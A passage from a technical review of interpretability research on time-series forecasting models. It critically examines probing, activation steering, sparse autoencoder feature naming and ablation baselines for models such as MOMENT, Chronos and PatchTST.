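Here A is the amplitude, P the period in steps, α the slope and β the height. In constant series, A and α are zero and β is a random number between −30 and 30. Rising series have a random slope between 0.5 and 1, and falling series have one between −1 and −0.5. Sine series have an amplitude of 50 and a period of 128 steps, with or without a slope. None of the series contains noise.

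They gave these series to MOMENT-Large, which takes in patches and learned to reconstruct masked ones, and to Chronos, which forecasts binned measurements. To find where a model distinguishes two classes, such as sine and constant, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden states at each layer and position. They then calculated the linear discriminant ratio, which compares the distance between the classes with the spread within them:

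LDR = (μ_s − μ_c)² / (σ_s² + σ_c²)

The μ are the average hidden states of the two classes and the σ² are their variances. If the averages are 5 and 2 and both variances are 1, the ratio is 9/2 = 4.5.

In MOMENT, the classes were most separable at particular layers. Distinguishing sine from constant series required patches from the whole series, whereas the first and last patches were enough to distinguish rising from falling series. High- and low-amplitude series were not notably more separable at any one location, which Wiliński and colleagues attributed to MOMENT's normalisation of its input.

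Normalisation affects the other classes too. Like the forecaster of Roger and colleagues, MOMENT centres and rescales each series, so all rising series become nearly the same line, from about −1.73 to 1.73. Sine series without a slope also become identical, because they share one period and one starting point. Testing a classifier on many copies of these two series is a poor test. Normalisation may also explain why the end patches were enough. A rising line starts near −1.73 and a falling one near 1.73, so the level of the first patch is enough to tell them apart without using slope. A direction found there could just as well represent a low starting value as a rising trend.

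The layer results are also less informative than they look. The study rescales its ratios to run from 0 to 1, so some layer always scores 1, even if it separates the classes badly. Neighbouring layers of MOMENT may also be partly interchangeable. When Wiliński and colleagues disabled layers 20 to 22, the model's average error in filling gaps did not rise on five of nine datasets.

### Steering with a matrix

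To steer a model from constant to sine, they computed the median hidden state of each class, entry by entry, at every layer and position. The steering matrix for layer i is the difference between the two, and steering adds it to the hidden states with strength λ:

S_i = M_i(sine) − M_i(constant)

h_i ← h_i + λS_i

If the median for the third patch is (1, 4) for sine series and (1, 1) for constant ones, the matrix contains (0, 3) at that position, and steering at full strength adds 3 to the second entry.

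When the input was a constant series, steering made MOMENT reconstruct, and Chronos forecast, a sine wave, a rising line or a falling line, depending on the steering matrix. An equal mix of the sine and trend matrices produced a rising wave. Matrices computed from averages worked as well as those computed from medians. A steering strength of 1 worked well for MOMENT, but Chronos required about 0.1. A later version of the paper recommends values between 0.1 and 2, because weaker steering often had no visible effect and stronger steering could produce meaningless output.

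Steering a single position did not work, possibly because of how the matrix is built. Every sine series starts at the same point of the same wave, so the matrix records the model's representation of that particular wave at each position. This makes it closer to a template for one 128-step cycle than to a general direction for periodicity, so there is no reason to expect it to produce a 24-step cycle. With random starting points, much of the wave might have cancelled out in the median, just as a cycle averaged over all its phases is flat.

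For MOMENT, the success is also less surprising than it seems. After normalisation, all constant series are the same, so the hidden states of a constant input equal the constant median. At the first layer steered, adding the full matrix therefore gives

M(constant) + M(sine) − M(constant) = M(sine)

and the rest of the network receives what a sine series would have given it. The steering at later layers pushes further the same way. A sine wave in the output confirms that the intervention works as intended, but it would be more impressive if the input were a noisy real series. Wiliński and colleagues leave open whether matrices from synthetic data can steer real series.

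They also show examples of steered outputs but give no success rate and no comparison with random matrices of the same size, which Singh and colleagues did make when steering music. The later version gives a count for one dataset, ECG5000, a collection of heartbeats. They computed a matrix from normal and abnormal recordings and used it to steer 30 normal heartbeats that a classifier on top of MOMENT had labelled correctly. After steering, the classifier labelled all 30 abnormal. But it had learned to separate the two classes in MOMENT's representation, and the matrix moves a typical normal heartbeat towards a typical abnormal one, so the labels could change even if the matrix captured nothing of medical interest.

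### Seven concepts, layer by layer

A harder task than separating two classes is to recover the number that went into the formula, such as the slope. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, tried this for seven concepts, all with random noise:

| Concept | How each series arises | Known numbers |
|---|---|---|
| AR(1) | φ times the previous value, plus noise | φ |
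| Level shift | Noise, plus Δ from time τ onwards | Δ, τ |
| Random walk | The previous value, plus a drift μ and noise | μ |
| Spectral | Sum of one or more sine waves, plus noise | Frequencies, amplitudes, phases |
| Time-warped sine | A sine wave with an unevenly stretched time axis, plus noise | Frequency, phase, strength of the warp |
| Trend | βt, plus noise | β |
| Variance shift | Noise whose standard deviation changes from σ₁ to σ₂ at time τ | σ₁, σ₂, τ |

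AR(1) is the standard name for a series in which each value depends on the previous one through a coefficient φ. With φ = 0.9, a value of 10 leads on average to 9, then 8.1, so the series drifts slowly back to zero. With φ near 0, the series is almost pure noise.

Pandey and colleagues ran the series through Chronos and MOMENT without training either model further. At each layer, they pooled the hidden states into one vector per series. They trained a linear probe on 80% of the series to predict the known numbers, validated it on the rest, and scored it by mean squared error.

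The probes recovered level shifts, trend slopes and φ from early layers with fairly low error. For most concepts, the error stopped falling after about the second layer, but variance shifts and the times at which a series changes became easier to recover deeper in the network. Spectral and time-warping properties were the hardest to recover throughout the network. Chronos gave lower errors than MOMENT for every concept. When Pandey and colleagues cropped the series to as little as a quarter of their length and then lengthened them again, the deeper layers benefited most from the added history.

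The comparison between layers is more reliable than the comparison between concepts, because mean squared error, as the study defines it, depends on the units of the number predicted. If frequencies lie evenly between 0 and 0.5 cycles per step, always guessing the average gives an error of 0.02. If change times lie evenly between steps 100 and 400, the same strategy gives 7,500. Ranking concepts therefore requires measuring each error relative to the error of such a guess. For spectral series, if a probe has to list the frequencies of two waves in the order the generator drew them, some error is also unavoidable, because swapping the waves leaves the series unchanged.

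Later evidence does support the low ranking of frequency. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamical Parameters*, probed nine forecasting models and scored each probe by the correlation between its estimates and the true values. They divided this by the correlation that an ideal estimator would reach if it knew the formula and everything else about the series. For the frequency of a sine wave, the nine models scored between 0.49 and 0.80. For the slope of a trend, eight scored about 1 and Google's TimesFM 3 scored 0.37. The probes also recovered trend from early layers, whereas their scores for frequency peaked past the midpoint of the network in seven models.

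### What a probe can recover without the network's help

Complex probes are not the only ones that can compute a property themselves. A linear probe can do so for slope, using values that the network merely passed on. The least-squares slope of a series x₁, …, x_T is

b = Σ (t − t̄) x_t / Σ (t − t̄)²

where t̄ is the average of the times. Because the times are known in advance, every measurement gets a fixed weight, and the slope is simply a weighted sum of the raw values. For nine values, the weights are −4/60, −3/60 and so on up to 4/60. Applied to the nine values around the rise of the 24-hour sine wave, they give the slope of 0.23 an hour.

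A patch model such as MOMENT first maps each patch x to h = Wx + c, where W is a matrix and c is an offset. If this step loses no information, any weighted sum of the values in x is also a weighted sum of the entries of h, apart from a constant. The least-squares slope of a patch is one such sum, so a linear probe can find it before the first transformer layer runs.

The strength of a cycle is different. The power of a series at frequency f is, up to a constant factor,

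P(f) = (Σ x_t cos 2πft)² + (Σ x_t sin 2πft)²

which contains squares and products of the measurements. Turning a series upside down leaves its power unchanged but reverses the sign of every weighted sum. Take the two-value series (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which oscillate equally strongly. With weights w₁ and w₂, a linear probe computes w₁ − w₂ for the first and w₂ − w₁ for the second. These average zero, which is also the result for the flat series (0, 0). More generally, if a wave is equally likely to start at any phase, every weighted sum of its raw values averages zero, whatever the wave's power or frequency. A linear probe on the raw values then can't do better than guess the average. Something nonlinear has to happen first.

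Kim and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Architecture Jointly Allocate Component Roles in Time Series Transformers*, draw the same distinction and confirm it for PatchTST. They call properties "innate" if a linear probe can recover them from the embedded patch, and "constructed" if the network needs a nonlinear step first. Directly after the embedding, probes on eight datasets classified patches as rising or falling with 94.9% to 99.9% accuracy. For variance, the average squared step between neighbouring values, and the evenness of the spectrum, each divided into four levels, accuracy was 27.7% to 54.9%, compared with 25% for guessing. After the first layer, accuracy on these three properties was 26.7 percentage points higher on average.

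We infer that this distinction partly explains Pandey and colleagues' results by layer, though they did not test this. A trend is accessible in early layers because its slope is a weighted sum of the values in the series. The size of a level shift is roughly one too, since it can be estimated by subtracting the average of the first half of the series from the average of the second. This gives all of Δ if the shift comes in the middle and half of Δ if it comes three quarters of the way through. Variance, frequency and the time of a shift that may go up or down are not weighted sums, so the network must first compute them. A probe on the raw values would have tested this directly. Yang and colleagues ran one on their own series, and it recovered slopes almost as well as possible but was close to useless for frequency.

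The explanation fails for AR(1). An AR(1) series is as likely as its upside-down version, so no weighted sum of the raw values is informative about φ. The usual estimate of φ uses products of neighbouring values. In the study by Yang and colleagues, linear probes on raw values did no better than chance, yet all nine models scored between 0.90 and 0.97. The networks evidently compute something related to φ, perhaps in one step. In a series with variance 1, the average squared step between neighbours is 2(1 − φ), which falls from 1 to 0.2 as φ rises from 0.5 to 0.9. In PatchTST, this average is one of the properties that became easier to recover in the first layer. That might explain why φ appears early, though PatchTST is a small model trained on one dataset at a time. The frequency of a single sine wave also determines the average squared step, but the frequencies in a sum of several waves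 cannot all be recovered from that one number.

The explanation also doesn't carry over directly to Chronos, which looks up a separate vector for every bin. If pooling means averaging, the pooled vectors before the first layer reflect how often each bin occurs but not the order. A rising series and its reverse then have the same pooled vector, so a probe would need at least one layer of attention to tell them apart. Variance depends only on how often each value occurs, so it might be accessible before the first layer. The form of the input matters even in PatchTST. When Kim and Kim fed it one measurement at a time instead of patches, its feed-forward modules, which transform each position separately, contributed 89% less to making constructed properties accessible, and attention contributed more than they did on six of eight datasets.

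Normalisation can also remove most of the difference between two slopes. Suppose two trends have slopes of 0.1 and 0.2 per step over 256 steps, with noise of standard deviation 1. After each series is divided by its own standard deviation, the slopes are 0.0134 and 0.0135. The direction of each trend is still obvious, but the best clue to its original steepness is now the noise level, which is about half as large in the steeper series. Pandey and colleagues normalise their trend series, so a probe that recovers β may be relying on noise as well as slope.

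The sine waves of Wiliński and colleagues are easy to separate from constant series because they all start at the same point in the cycle. Multiplying each value by sin(2πt/128) and summing over one cycle gives 3,200 for every sine series without a slope and zero for every constant one. A linear classifier could therefore separate the two classes perfectly from the raw data, so its success on MOMENT's hidden states doesn't show that the model has a concept of periodicity.

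### When two concepts occur together

Real series usually contain several patterns at once, so Pandey and colleagues also combined their concepts in pairs. They made some combinations by adding two series together. In the others, the series follows the first concept, switches to the second somewhere between 20% and 40% of the way through, and returns to the first between 60% and 80%. Shifts in height prevent jumps at the joins.

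Two tests of the combinations gave results that seem to conflict. Probes trained on single concepts did worse on combined series, which the paper describes as interference. But the sum of the vectors of two single-concept series pointed in almost the same direction as the vector of the combined series in most layers of Chronos, with a cosine similarity close to 1 (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones). The main exception was spectral plus level shift, whose sum was much further from the combined vector.

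Cosine similarity can be high even when information has been lost. Suppose all hidden states share a large component, and the vectors for two concepts are (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their sum is (20, 1, 1). If the combined series had the vector (10, 0, 0), without either concept, its cosine similarity with the sum would still be 0.998. The distances that Pandey and colleagues also measured are less prone to this problem. It would help to know how similar the sum is to the vector of an unrelated combination.

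Worse probe scores don't necessarily mean that the concepts interfere inside the model. The sum of two independent series with variance 1 has a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a model that normalises its input receives each component at 71% of its original strength. A probe trained on single trends would underestimate the slope even if the model represented both components perfectly. The switching series cause a similar problem, because the second concept occupies only 20% to 60% of each series and pooling mixes it with the rest.

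### What a synthetic vocabulary leaves out

The concepts in these studies are limited to those the generator can produce. If a forecasting model has learned to recognise public holidays or a stuck sensor, none of the seven formulas will reveal it. Synthetic series can also label the features of a sparse dictionary, with the same limitation.

The names given to these directions are also less certain than the formulas suggest, because each direction depends on both classes used to find it. Sine and constant series differ in periodicity, but also in whether they vary, how smoothly they vary and how often they cross their mean. The difference between their hidden states includes all of this. To isolate periodicity, one would have to compare sine waves with non-repeating series that are equally smooth and variable. The name would be better justified for a direction that separated several such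 pairs than for one based on a single contrast.

One can steer a forecast without writing a formula at all. The procedure in *time2time* (2025) takes a "style" series and a target series. At one layer, it replaces the mean and standard deviation of the target's hidden states over time with those of the style series:

h′ = σ_style · (h − μ_target)/σ_target + μ_style

The style series can be a recording of a rare event that nobody could write as an equation. But the mean and standard deviation carry over everything about the recording that affects them, including its volatility and the peculiarities of its source. This makes the change much harder to name than one made with a sine wave.

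### Steered forecasts and ordinary forecasts

Steering can show that changing a direction changes the forecast, which a probe cannot show. As with language models, though, it doesn't show that the model uses that direction without steering, because a network turns any vector it receives into a forecast, including vectors that real input would rarely or never produce.

Yang and colleagues therefore measured how forecasts change when the concept changes in the input. They generated pairs of histories that differ in one property, such as slope, and share everything else, including the noise. They compared the difference between a model's two forecasts with the difference between the two correct continuations. A score of 1 means the model's forecast changes about as much as an ideal forecaster's would if it knew the formula, 0 means there is no change of the right shape, and a negative score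 means the forecast changes in the wrong direction.

Across nine models and seven properties, the median score was only 0.46, while the probes' median was 0.98. The gap is clearest for trend. A linear probe could recover the slope almost perfectly in eight models, but the forecasts of three of these, Time-MoE, TTM-R2 and Timer-XL, moved in the wrong direction. Timer-XL had the lowest score, −0.82, which means that if the slope of the history rises by 0.05 per step, the slope of the forecast falls by about 0.04. Other models did well, and Chronos-2, which takes in patches, unlike the original Chronos, scored 0.91.

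The gap persists with real data. Yang and colleagues added lines and sine waves to real measurements from ETTh1, a standard forecasting dataset. The models' responses to a change in the line's slope scored −1.40 when the line was weak and −0.62 even when it was strong. With strong lines, the scores were 0.89 on electricity data and 0.71 on weather data. The same models can therefore follow a trend added to one dataset but move in the opposite direction when a trend is added to another.

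They also steered the models by calculating, for each input, the small change in the hidden states that ought to produce the correct response, and applying it. This worked for all 63 combinations of model and property, with a median score of 1.00. So a model may ignore a change of slope in its input, or respond to it backwards, and still produce the right forecast when someone edits its hidden states. The changes caused by the input were almost perpendicular to the calculated ones, with a median cosine of 0.03. This is partly due to geometry, because the forecasts had 16 values, so for any given input at most 16 independent directions can have an immediate effect on them, out of the hundreds available in most of the models. The weak responses to the input are therefore stronger evidence than the low cosine that successful steering does not show that a model ordinarily uses the property.

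The steering matrices of Wiliński and colleagues are more natural in one respect, because they come from differences between hidden states that real inputs produced. But showing that a model relies on such a direction would require removing it while the model processes series with a trend, and checking that the forecasts lose the trend and little else. Neither of the two studies that started from named concepts did this.

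Kim and Kim tried something similar with PatchTST, repeatedly removing directions until a linear probe could no longer recover a given property. This removed 33% to 94% of the 128 dimensions, and the effect on forecasts was inconclusive compared with a random-label control. A network that loses that much of its hidden state may forecast worse for reasons unrelated to the property.

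## A sparse dictionary for the Chronos forecasting model

A sparse autoencoder learns directions that researchers name afterward, whereas a search for a named concept starts with the name. In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on Chronos-T5-Large, a 710-million-parameter version of Chronos. Mishra named the features by comparing them with synthetic series, then removed some features to see whether the forecasts got worse. The paper presents this as the first use of sparse autoencoders on a time series foundation model, although *Finding the Zeitgeist in Time Series Foundation Models* describes similar work from about the same time.

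### Naming by correlation

Chronos-T5 has an encoder and a decoder, each with 24 layers. The encoder turns the history of a series into hidden states, one for each measurement. The decoder then produces the forecast step by step, choosing one of 4,096 bins each time. It receives information about the history from the encoder's last layer through cross-attention modules.

Mishra trained a separate TopK autoencoder at each of six points: encoder layers 5, 11 and 23 (counting from zero, so 23 is the last), decoder layers 11 and 23, and the output of the cross-attention in decoder layer 11. A hidden state has 1,024 entries, and each dictionary has 8,192 features, of which 64 are active at a time. Across the six dictionaries, there were 49,152 features to name.

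Mishra named the features using synthetic series with known properties, such as trends, seasonal cycles and level shifts. Each feature got the name of the property that had the highest Pearson correlation with its activations. Suppose four series contain upward shifts of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and a feature's activations on them are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The correlation between shift size and activation is 0.89. If the slopes of the same series are 0, 1, 0 and 1, the correlation between slope and activation is zero, so the feature gets the name "level shift up".

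There are eleven categories: upward and downward trend, upward and downward level shift, high and low frequency, high and low volatility, seasonality, noise, and "unknown" for features whose highest correlation falls below a threshold. The procedure takes seconds and nobody has to interpret a plot. These are the results for the encoder:

| Name | Layer 5 | Layer 11 | Layer 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level shift up | 66 | 1,024 | 1,097 |
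| Level shift down | 46 | under 10 | 210 |
| Trend up | 48 | 220 | 228 |
| Trend down | 11 | 16 | 89 |
| Seasonality | 12 | 45 | 1,439 |
| High frequency | 97 | 91 | 668 |
| Low frequency | 10 | under 10 | 456 |
| High volatility | 68 | 268 | 260 |
| Low volatility | 14 | 28 | 138 |
| Noise | 32 | 413 | 315 |
| Share of features with a name | 4.9% | 25.8% | 59.8% |
| Share of features active | 4.8% | 23.3% | 54.0% |

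Across all six dictionaries, 17.2% of the features got a name. The share was highest in the last encoder layer, at 59.8%, and lowest in decoder layer 11, at 3.1%. Mishra describes the last encoder layer as the semantically richest and the middle encoder layer as a hub for detecting change.

In the bottom two rows of the table, the share of features with a name is almost the same as the share that are active at all, so most of the "unknown" features may be dead. (The named share is slightly higher in every layer, so the two counts probably come from different data or cut-offs.) If most unknown features are dead, the last encoder layer has more named features mainly because more of its dictionary is in use, and we can infer little from the low shares in other layers about how hard the live features are to name.

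The share also depends on the threshold, which Mishra does not give. In a test with 100 synthetic series and 8,192 features whose activations are pure noise, about 100 features would still correlate well enough with one of the ten properties to get a name at a threshold of 0.3, and about 1,700 would at 0.2. Repeating the procedure with the properties shuffled among the series would show how many names to expect by chance. Revising the classifier to take better account of direction also raised the share from 15.3% to 17.2%.

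### A name that 1,024 features share

In layer 11, almost half of the named features are called "level shift up". This label narrows the candidates from 8,192 features to 1,024, but it doesn't distinguish a feature from the other 1,023 in the group. Only 64 features can be active at any one position, so the group's members must differ in some way, or at least be active at different times. On average, each can be active at no more than one position in sixteen. Some may respond to large jumps and others to small ones, or to the first hours after a jump. A dictionary of 8,192 features ought to bring out these differences, but they are lost when the features are described with only ten names.

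Some of the 1,024 features may not respond to jumps at all. A series that jumps to a higher level halfway through has a correlation of 0.87 with a straight rising line, so a feature that responds to any series ending higher than it began could be named for either pattern. The procedure keeps only the highest-scoring name, even if the second scores almost as high.

Another reason for doubt is that layer 11 has 1,244 features named after an upward shift or trend but at most 25 named after a downward one. A hub for detecting change should detect both. Perhaps many of the features named after upward changes respond to something else that the upward series in the synthetic set had in common, such as high values near the end.

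The number 1,024 is strange because it is exactly one eighth of the dictionary size and also the width of the hidden state. This may be a coincidence, but Mishra periodically reset dead features during training, and features reset together could have become near-copies of one another. Measuring the angles between their directions would show whether they did.

Mishra does not report testing the names on series that weren't used to assign them. A test of "level shift up" could include jumps combined with unfamiliar trends and noise, as well as steady rises without a jump. For now, the name is the best match among ten options on one set of artificial series. Mishra calls the classifier heuristic and lists its low coverage, especially in the decoder, as a limitation.

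### The forecast error score

To find out whether the features matter for forecasting, one needs a measure of how good a forecast is. Chronos draws several possible continuations instead of giving a single one, so the measure has to compare a set of samples with one actual outcome. Mishra uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). For an outcome y, it is

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast and E stands for the average. The first term is the average distance between forecast and outcome. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, which gives credit for admitting uncertainty.

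Suppose four samples for tomorrow's temperature are 8, 10, 10 and 12 degrees, and the actual temperature is 11. The average distance between a sample and the actual temperature is 1.5. The average distance between two samples is also 1.5, counting all sixteen ordered pairs, including each sample with itself. The CRPS is the first average minus half the second, or 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. If all four samples had been 10, the second average would be zero and the CRPS would be 1, which is worse because lower scores are better. The score has the same units as the data, so whether a rise of 2 is trivial or serious depends on the scale of the series.

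### 392 ablations

Mishra ran the ablations on ETT, a benchmark of measurements from electricity transformers. For each window of data, Mishra passed the hidden states at one encoder layer through the autoencoder, set one feature to zero, and replaced the original hidden states with the decoded result in the forward pass. Mishra then recorded the CRPS after this replacement minus the CRPS of the unmodified model. Most runs used 256 windows with four forecast samples per window, but a larger run on the last encoder layer used 1,024 windows with eight samples per window.

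| Encoder layer | Features tested | Mean rise in CRPS | Median | Maximum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 3.05 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 11 | 64 | 5.15 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
| 23 | 64 | 3.73 | 2.98 | 11.65 | 2.07 |
| 23, larger run | 200 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.44 | 0.03 |

All 392 ablations raised the error. Mishra concludes that the model uses the information in every feature tested, and that the remaining features cannot make up for its loss.

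In a second experiment, Mishra removed features cumulatively, from one up to 64. In layer 11, the CRPS rose from 2.61 with one feature removed to 25.32 with all 64 removed. In layer 5, it rose from 7.05 to 21.54, but in the last encoder layer it fell from 3.62 to 2.73. Mishra suggests that some features in that last layer help Chronos with other kinds of data but worsen its forecasts on ETT, so removing them adapts the model to the dataset. The larger run gives little support to this idea. The CRPS there only fell from 3.59 with one feature removed to 3.58 with 200 removed, so the earlier improvement may well have been noise.

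### The missing baseline

In the larger run, removing any one of the 200 features raised the error by about 2.37, and removing the other 199 as well did not change it further. These two results are hard to reconcile if the features themselves caused the increase.

The simplest explanation, which is our inference and not Mishra's, is that the rise of 2.37 comes from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction. Each ablation makes two changes at once: it replaces the hidden state h with the reconstruction ĥ, and it removes feature j from ĥ. If C(h) stands for the CRPS when the rest of the network receives h, and ĥ₋ⱼ is the reconstruction without feature j, the recorded figure splits into two parts:

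C(ĥ₋ⱼ) − C(h) = [C(ĥ) − C(h)] + [C(ĥ₋ⱼ) − C(ĥ)]

The first bracket measures how much the reconstruction worsens the forecast, which is the same for every feature in a layer, and only the second depends on feature j. If the second is close to zero for all 200 features, every ablation gives nearly the same positive number, and removing more features changes nothing. The larger run shows this pattern. Even a dead feature would appear to matter, because the reconstruction still replaces the hidden state when setting the feature to zero has no effect.

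With one feature removed, the CRPS was 3.59, and the removal accounted for about 2.37 of that. The untouched model must therefore have scored about 1.22, so inserting the reconstruction roughly tripled the error. The cumulative runs also fit this explanation. The untouched model's CRPS is the same whichever layer is studied, but after one removal the scores for the three layers were 7.05, 2.61 and 3.62. Differences in reconstruction quality could explain this, although the first feature removed may also have contributed, especially in layer 5.

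The increases in error could in principle also be almost identical because each of the 200 features is indispensable and removing any one of them does the maximum damage, but this is unlikely. At most 64 features are active at any position, so at least 136 of the 200 are already zero there. Removing features that are active at different times and to different degrees would be very unlikely to raise the error by almost exactly the same amount each time.

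The correct baseline is C(ĥ), the error with the full reconstruction and no feature removed. Subtracting it leaves only the second bracket. Liu and Xie (2026) measure a feature's effect this way in *TSAE*. Stevens and colleagues instead added the reconstruction error back in their vision models, which makes the untouched model the right baseline.

Measuring how much reconstruction raises the forecast error takes only one additional run. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) replaced the internal activations of a single-layer PatchTST with their reconstructions, which raised the forecast error by 1.7% to 3.3% on electricity data and by less than 0.6% on weather data. Increases this small would barely affect a comparison between features. Mishra reports neither the increase for Chronos nor how accurately the autoencoders reconstruct its hidden states.

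If reconstruction alone makes the forecasts much worse, even the flat result in the last encoder layer is ambiguous. The 200 features may be unimportant or mostly inactive on ETT, or the reconstruction may have damaged the forecasts so badly that removing the features made little further difference.

### The middle layer

This objection is weaker for layer 11, because any error the reconstruction adds is the same for every feature and cannot create differences between features. Removing feature 4616 raised the CRPS by 38.61, about thirty times the median rise, and the reconstruction can hardly account for a gap of that size. In the cumulative run, the reconstruction was already in place at the start, and the error still rose by almost 23 as Mishra removed more features.

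Noise is a bigger worry here. In the last encoder layer, results also varied widely in the first run, with a standard deviation of 2.07 and a maximum of 11.65. In the larger run, the standard deviation fell to 0.03 and the maximum to 2.44. Using eight times as many forecasts should reduce ordinary sampling noise by a factor of about three, but the standard deviation fell by a factor of about seventy, so a few extreme forecasts may have distorted the first run. Mishra never repeated the middle-layer test at the larger size, and describes the small runs as directional but statistically limited. The cumulative rise in layer 11 is probably too large to be only noise, but the ranking of single features could change.

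The figure for feature 4616 is also higher than the cumulative run would suggest. With that feature alone removed, the CRPS must have been at least 38.61, but with 64 features removed, apparently including 4616, it was only 25.32. The same thing happened in layer 5, where the worst single removal added 26.32 but the CRPS after 64 removals was 21.54. Noise could explain this, as could features that partly cancel each other out. For example, if a hidden state contains 10·(1, 0) and 9·(−1, 0), the two add up to (1, 0). Removing only the first leaves (−9, 0), which is much farther from the original than the (0, 0) left by removing both.

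A large rise in error may therefore reflect the size of the vector removed more than the importance of the information it carries. Mishra chose features by the norm of their decoder directions, which favours large vectors, and did not compare the ablations with other vectors of equal size, as Liu and Deng did for language models. Without that comparison, the middle-layer results show that the forecasts are sensitive to some of these directions, but not that the sensitivity is related to the patterns they supposedly represent.

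The evidence linking features' importance to their names is weaker still. Mishra infers from layer 11 that Chronos relies on detecting abrupt changes, not on recognising periodic patterns. But this inference combines the names of all the features in the layer with the effect of ablating 64 of them, and the paper does not report the names of those 64. The last encoder layer has even more features named "level shift up", and removing 200 features there had no effect. One could test the claim by removing the features named after level shifts, then the same number named after seasonality, and comparing how much the forecasts worsen on series with jumps and series with cycles.

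Some evidence, however, suggests that Chronos does use repetition in its input. In *Universal Redundancies in Time Series Foundation Models*, Bao, Vattikuti and colleagues (2026) studied Chronos-T5-Base, a smaller version of the model, and four other forecasters. They found that such models often repeat long stretches of their input, and that removing a single attention head from Chronos can break this behaviour. Copying an earlier stretch is a natural way to continue a periodic series.

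Bao and colleagues also removed whole layers, and found that all five models tolerated the loss of some of them, particularly in the middle. This may be consistent with Mishra's description of the middle encoder as a bottleneck, because Bao and colleagues deleted what one layer adds to the hidden states, whereas Mishra edited the running total built by all the layers up to that point. A layer can add little to a total that the forecasts depend on heavily. The two studies also used different model sizes and data, since the tests on Chronos-T5-Base used chaotic systems instead of ETT. Still, a model that can lose an entire layer evidently has some redundancy, which makes it less plausible that the loss of any single feature is irreparable.

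Mishra also argues that the more richly a layer's features can be named, the less important the layer is. The ablation table doesn't support this as a general rule. Layer 5 has the fewest named features and also the lowest mean rise in error. The median rise in error contradicts the claim too, since it grows from 0.95 to 2.98 as the share of named features increases, though reconstruction error may well account for most of that growth. Tests on three layers of one model, all using ETT, could at most suggest such a relationship. Mishra acknowledges the restriction to a single model and dataset.

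### Two systems named TimeSAE

*TimeSAE*, an ICLR 2026 workshop paper, applied sparse autoencoders to MOMENT, the patch-based model that Wiliński and colleagues steered with matrices. The dictionary's reported sparsity of 99.9% means that about one feature in a thousand is active. That would be about eight features in a dictionary of 8,192, compared with Mishra's 64. The reconstruction has an R² of 0.79, so it misses 21% of the variation in the hidden states. Ablating features by inserting this reconstruction would require the same baseline as for Chronos.

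The paper's main causal evidence is steering. Increasing certain features shifted MOMENT's forecasts in a predictable, linear way, and the paper describes the features as orthogonal control knobs. Adding a direction to the original hidden state would avoid the reconstruction problem, but linearity is weak evidence that a feature represents a concept. For small steps, a network's output changes roughly linearly along any direction d:

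f(h + αd) ≈ f(h) + αJd

Here f(h) is the forecast, and the matrix J contains the derivatives of the forecast with respect to each entry of the hidden state. Doubling a small α doubles the shift, even if d is random. A stronger test would compare the features with random directions of the same length and check whether each feature changes the property it is named after. If a trend feature controls the trend separately, increasing it should change the slope of the forecast without changing its daily cycle. The paper concludes that its results confirm the linear representation hypothesis for time series, but that conclusion would need this kind of evidence from many features.

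Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) designed the other *TimeSAE* to explain forecasters and classifiers whose hidden states are out of reach, for example because a company offers only the predictions. Their sparse autoencoder breaks down the series itself rather than the model's hidden states. The encoder turns a series x into a few active concepts, and the decoder turns them back into a series x̃, for which the black-box model should give nearly the same prediction as for x. To measure a concept's effect, they change its activation, decode the result into a new series, and see how the model's prediction changes.

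Oublal and colleagues prove that this procedure ranks the effects of two concepts correctly if its approximation errors are small enough. They tested it on eight datasets and released recordings of long jumpers in which experts had labelled phases such as the run-up and take-off. The method can show which patterns in the input change a prediction, even when the model's internals are inaccessible. But the dictionary is built from the data rather than the network's hidden states, so a concept that strongly affects the predictions need not correspond to any direction in those states.

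## Shape statistics as descriptions of forecasting features

Besides using synthetic series, researchers can name features without reading plots by computing statistics from the real measurements, such as the slope of each patch, and checking which ones rise and fall with a feature's activation. Liu and Xie do this for PatchTST, which is not a foundation model because users train it on one dataset at a time. They call their dictionary TSAE and the accompanying set of tests TSEVAL. They use these statistics in place of names, so the list of statistics is as important as the dictionary.

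### A dictionary for several variables

Most forecasting datasets record several variables at once. ETT, for example, records six measures of electrical load and one of the transformer's oil temperature. PatchTST processes each variable as a separate series, so each hidden state belongs to one variable and one patch of 16 values. An ordinary dictionary ignores which variable a hidden state came from. Liu and Xie worry that a single feature may then represent one pattern in the load and a different one in the oil temperature, and no name would fit both.

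TSAE therefore adds a small private dictionary for each variable to a dictionary that all variables share:

ĥ = D_shared z_shared + D_c z_c + b

Here c is the variable that the hidden state h belongs to, so a hidden state for oil temperature can use only the shared features and the oil-temperature features. Nothing forces common patterns into the shared dictionary, but each private dictionary has only 256 features, compared with 1,792 shared ones, which encourages the autoencoder to use the private ones only for patterns peculiar to one variable.

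The second change concerns the strength of activations. If an activation is supposed to track slope, the distortion caused by an L1 penalty matters. Suppose a hidden state contains a feature at strength 3, and the loss is (3 − z)² + 2z. The minimum is at z = 2. At strength 6 it is at z = 5, so a pattern twice as strong gets an activation 2.5 times as large, and a pattern of strength 0.8 gets none. TSAE separates the two decisions:

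z = m(h) if g(h) > 0, and z = 0 otherwise

The gate g determines whether the feature is present, m estimates its strength, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the gate. This has a limited effect on naming, because subtracting the same amount from every activation doesn't change a correlation. The L1 penalty harms the comparison with slope mainly by deleting weak activations.

Thirdly, TSAE penalises features that switch on or off between similar neighbouring patches. For patches p and p + 1 of the same variable, the penalty is

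w · ‖z_{p+1} − z_p‖₁, with w = exp(−dist²/2)

where dist is the root mean square difference between the two normalised patches. If they differ by 0.1, w is 0.995 and any change of features is costly. If they differ by 2, perhaps because of a spike, w is 0.14 and the features can change almost freely. A feature that responds to one of two nearly identical patches but not to the other can't be described by any statistic of their shape.

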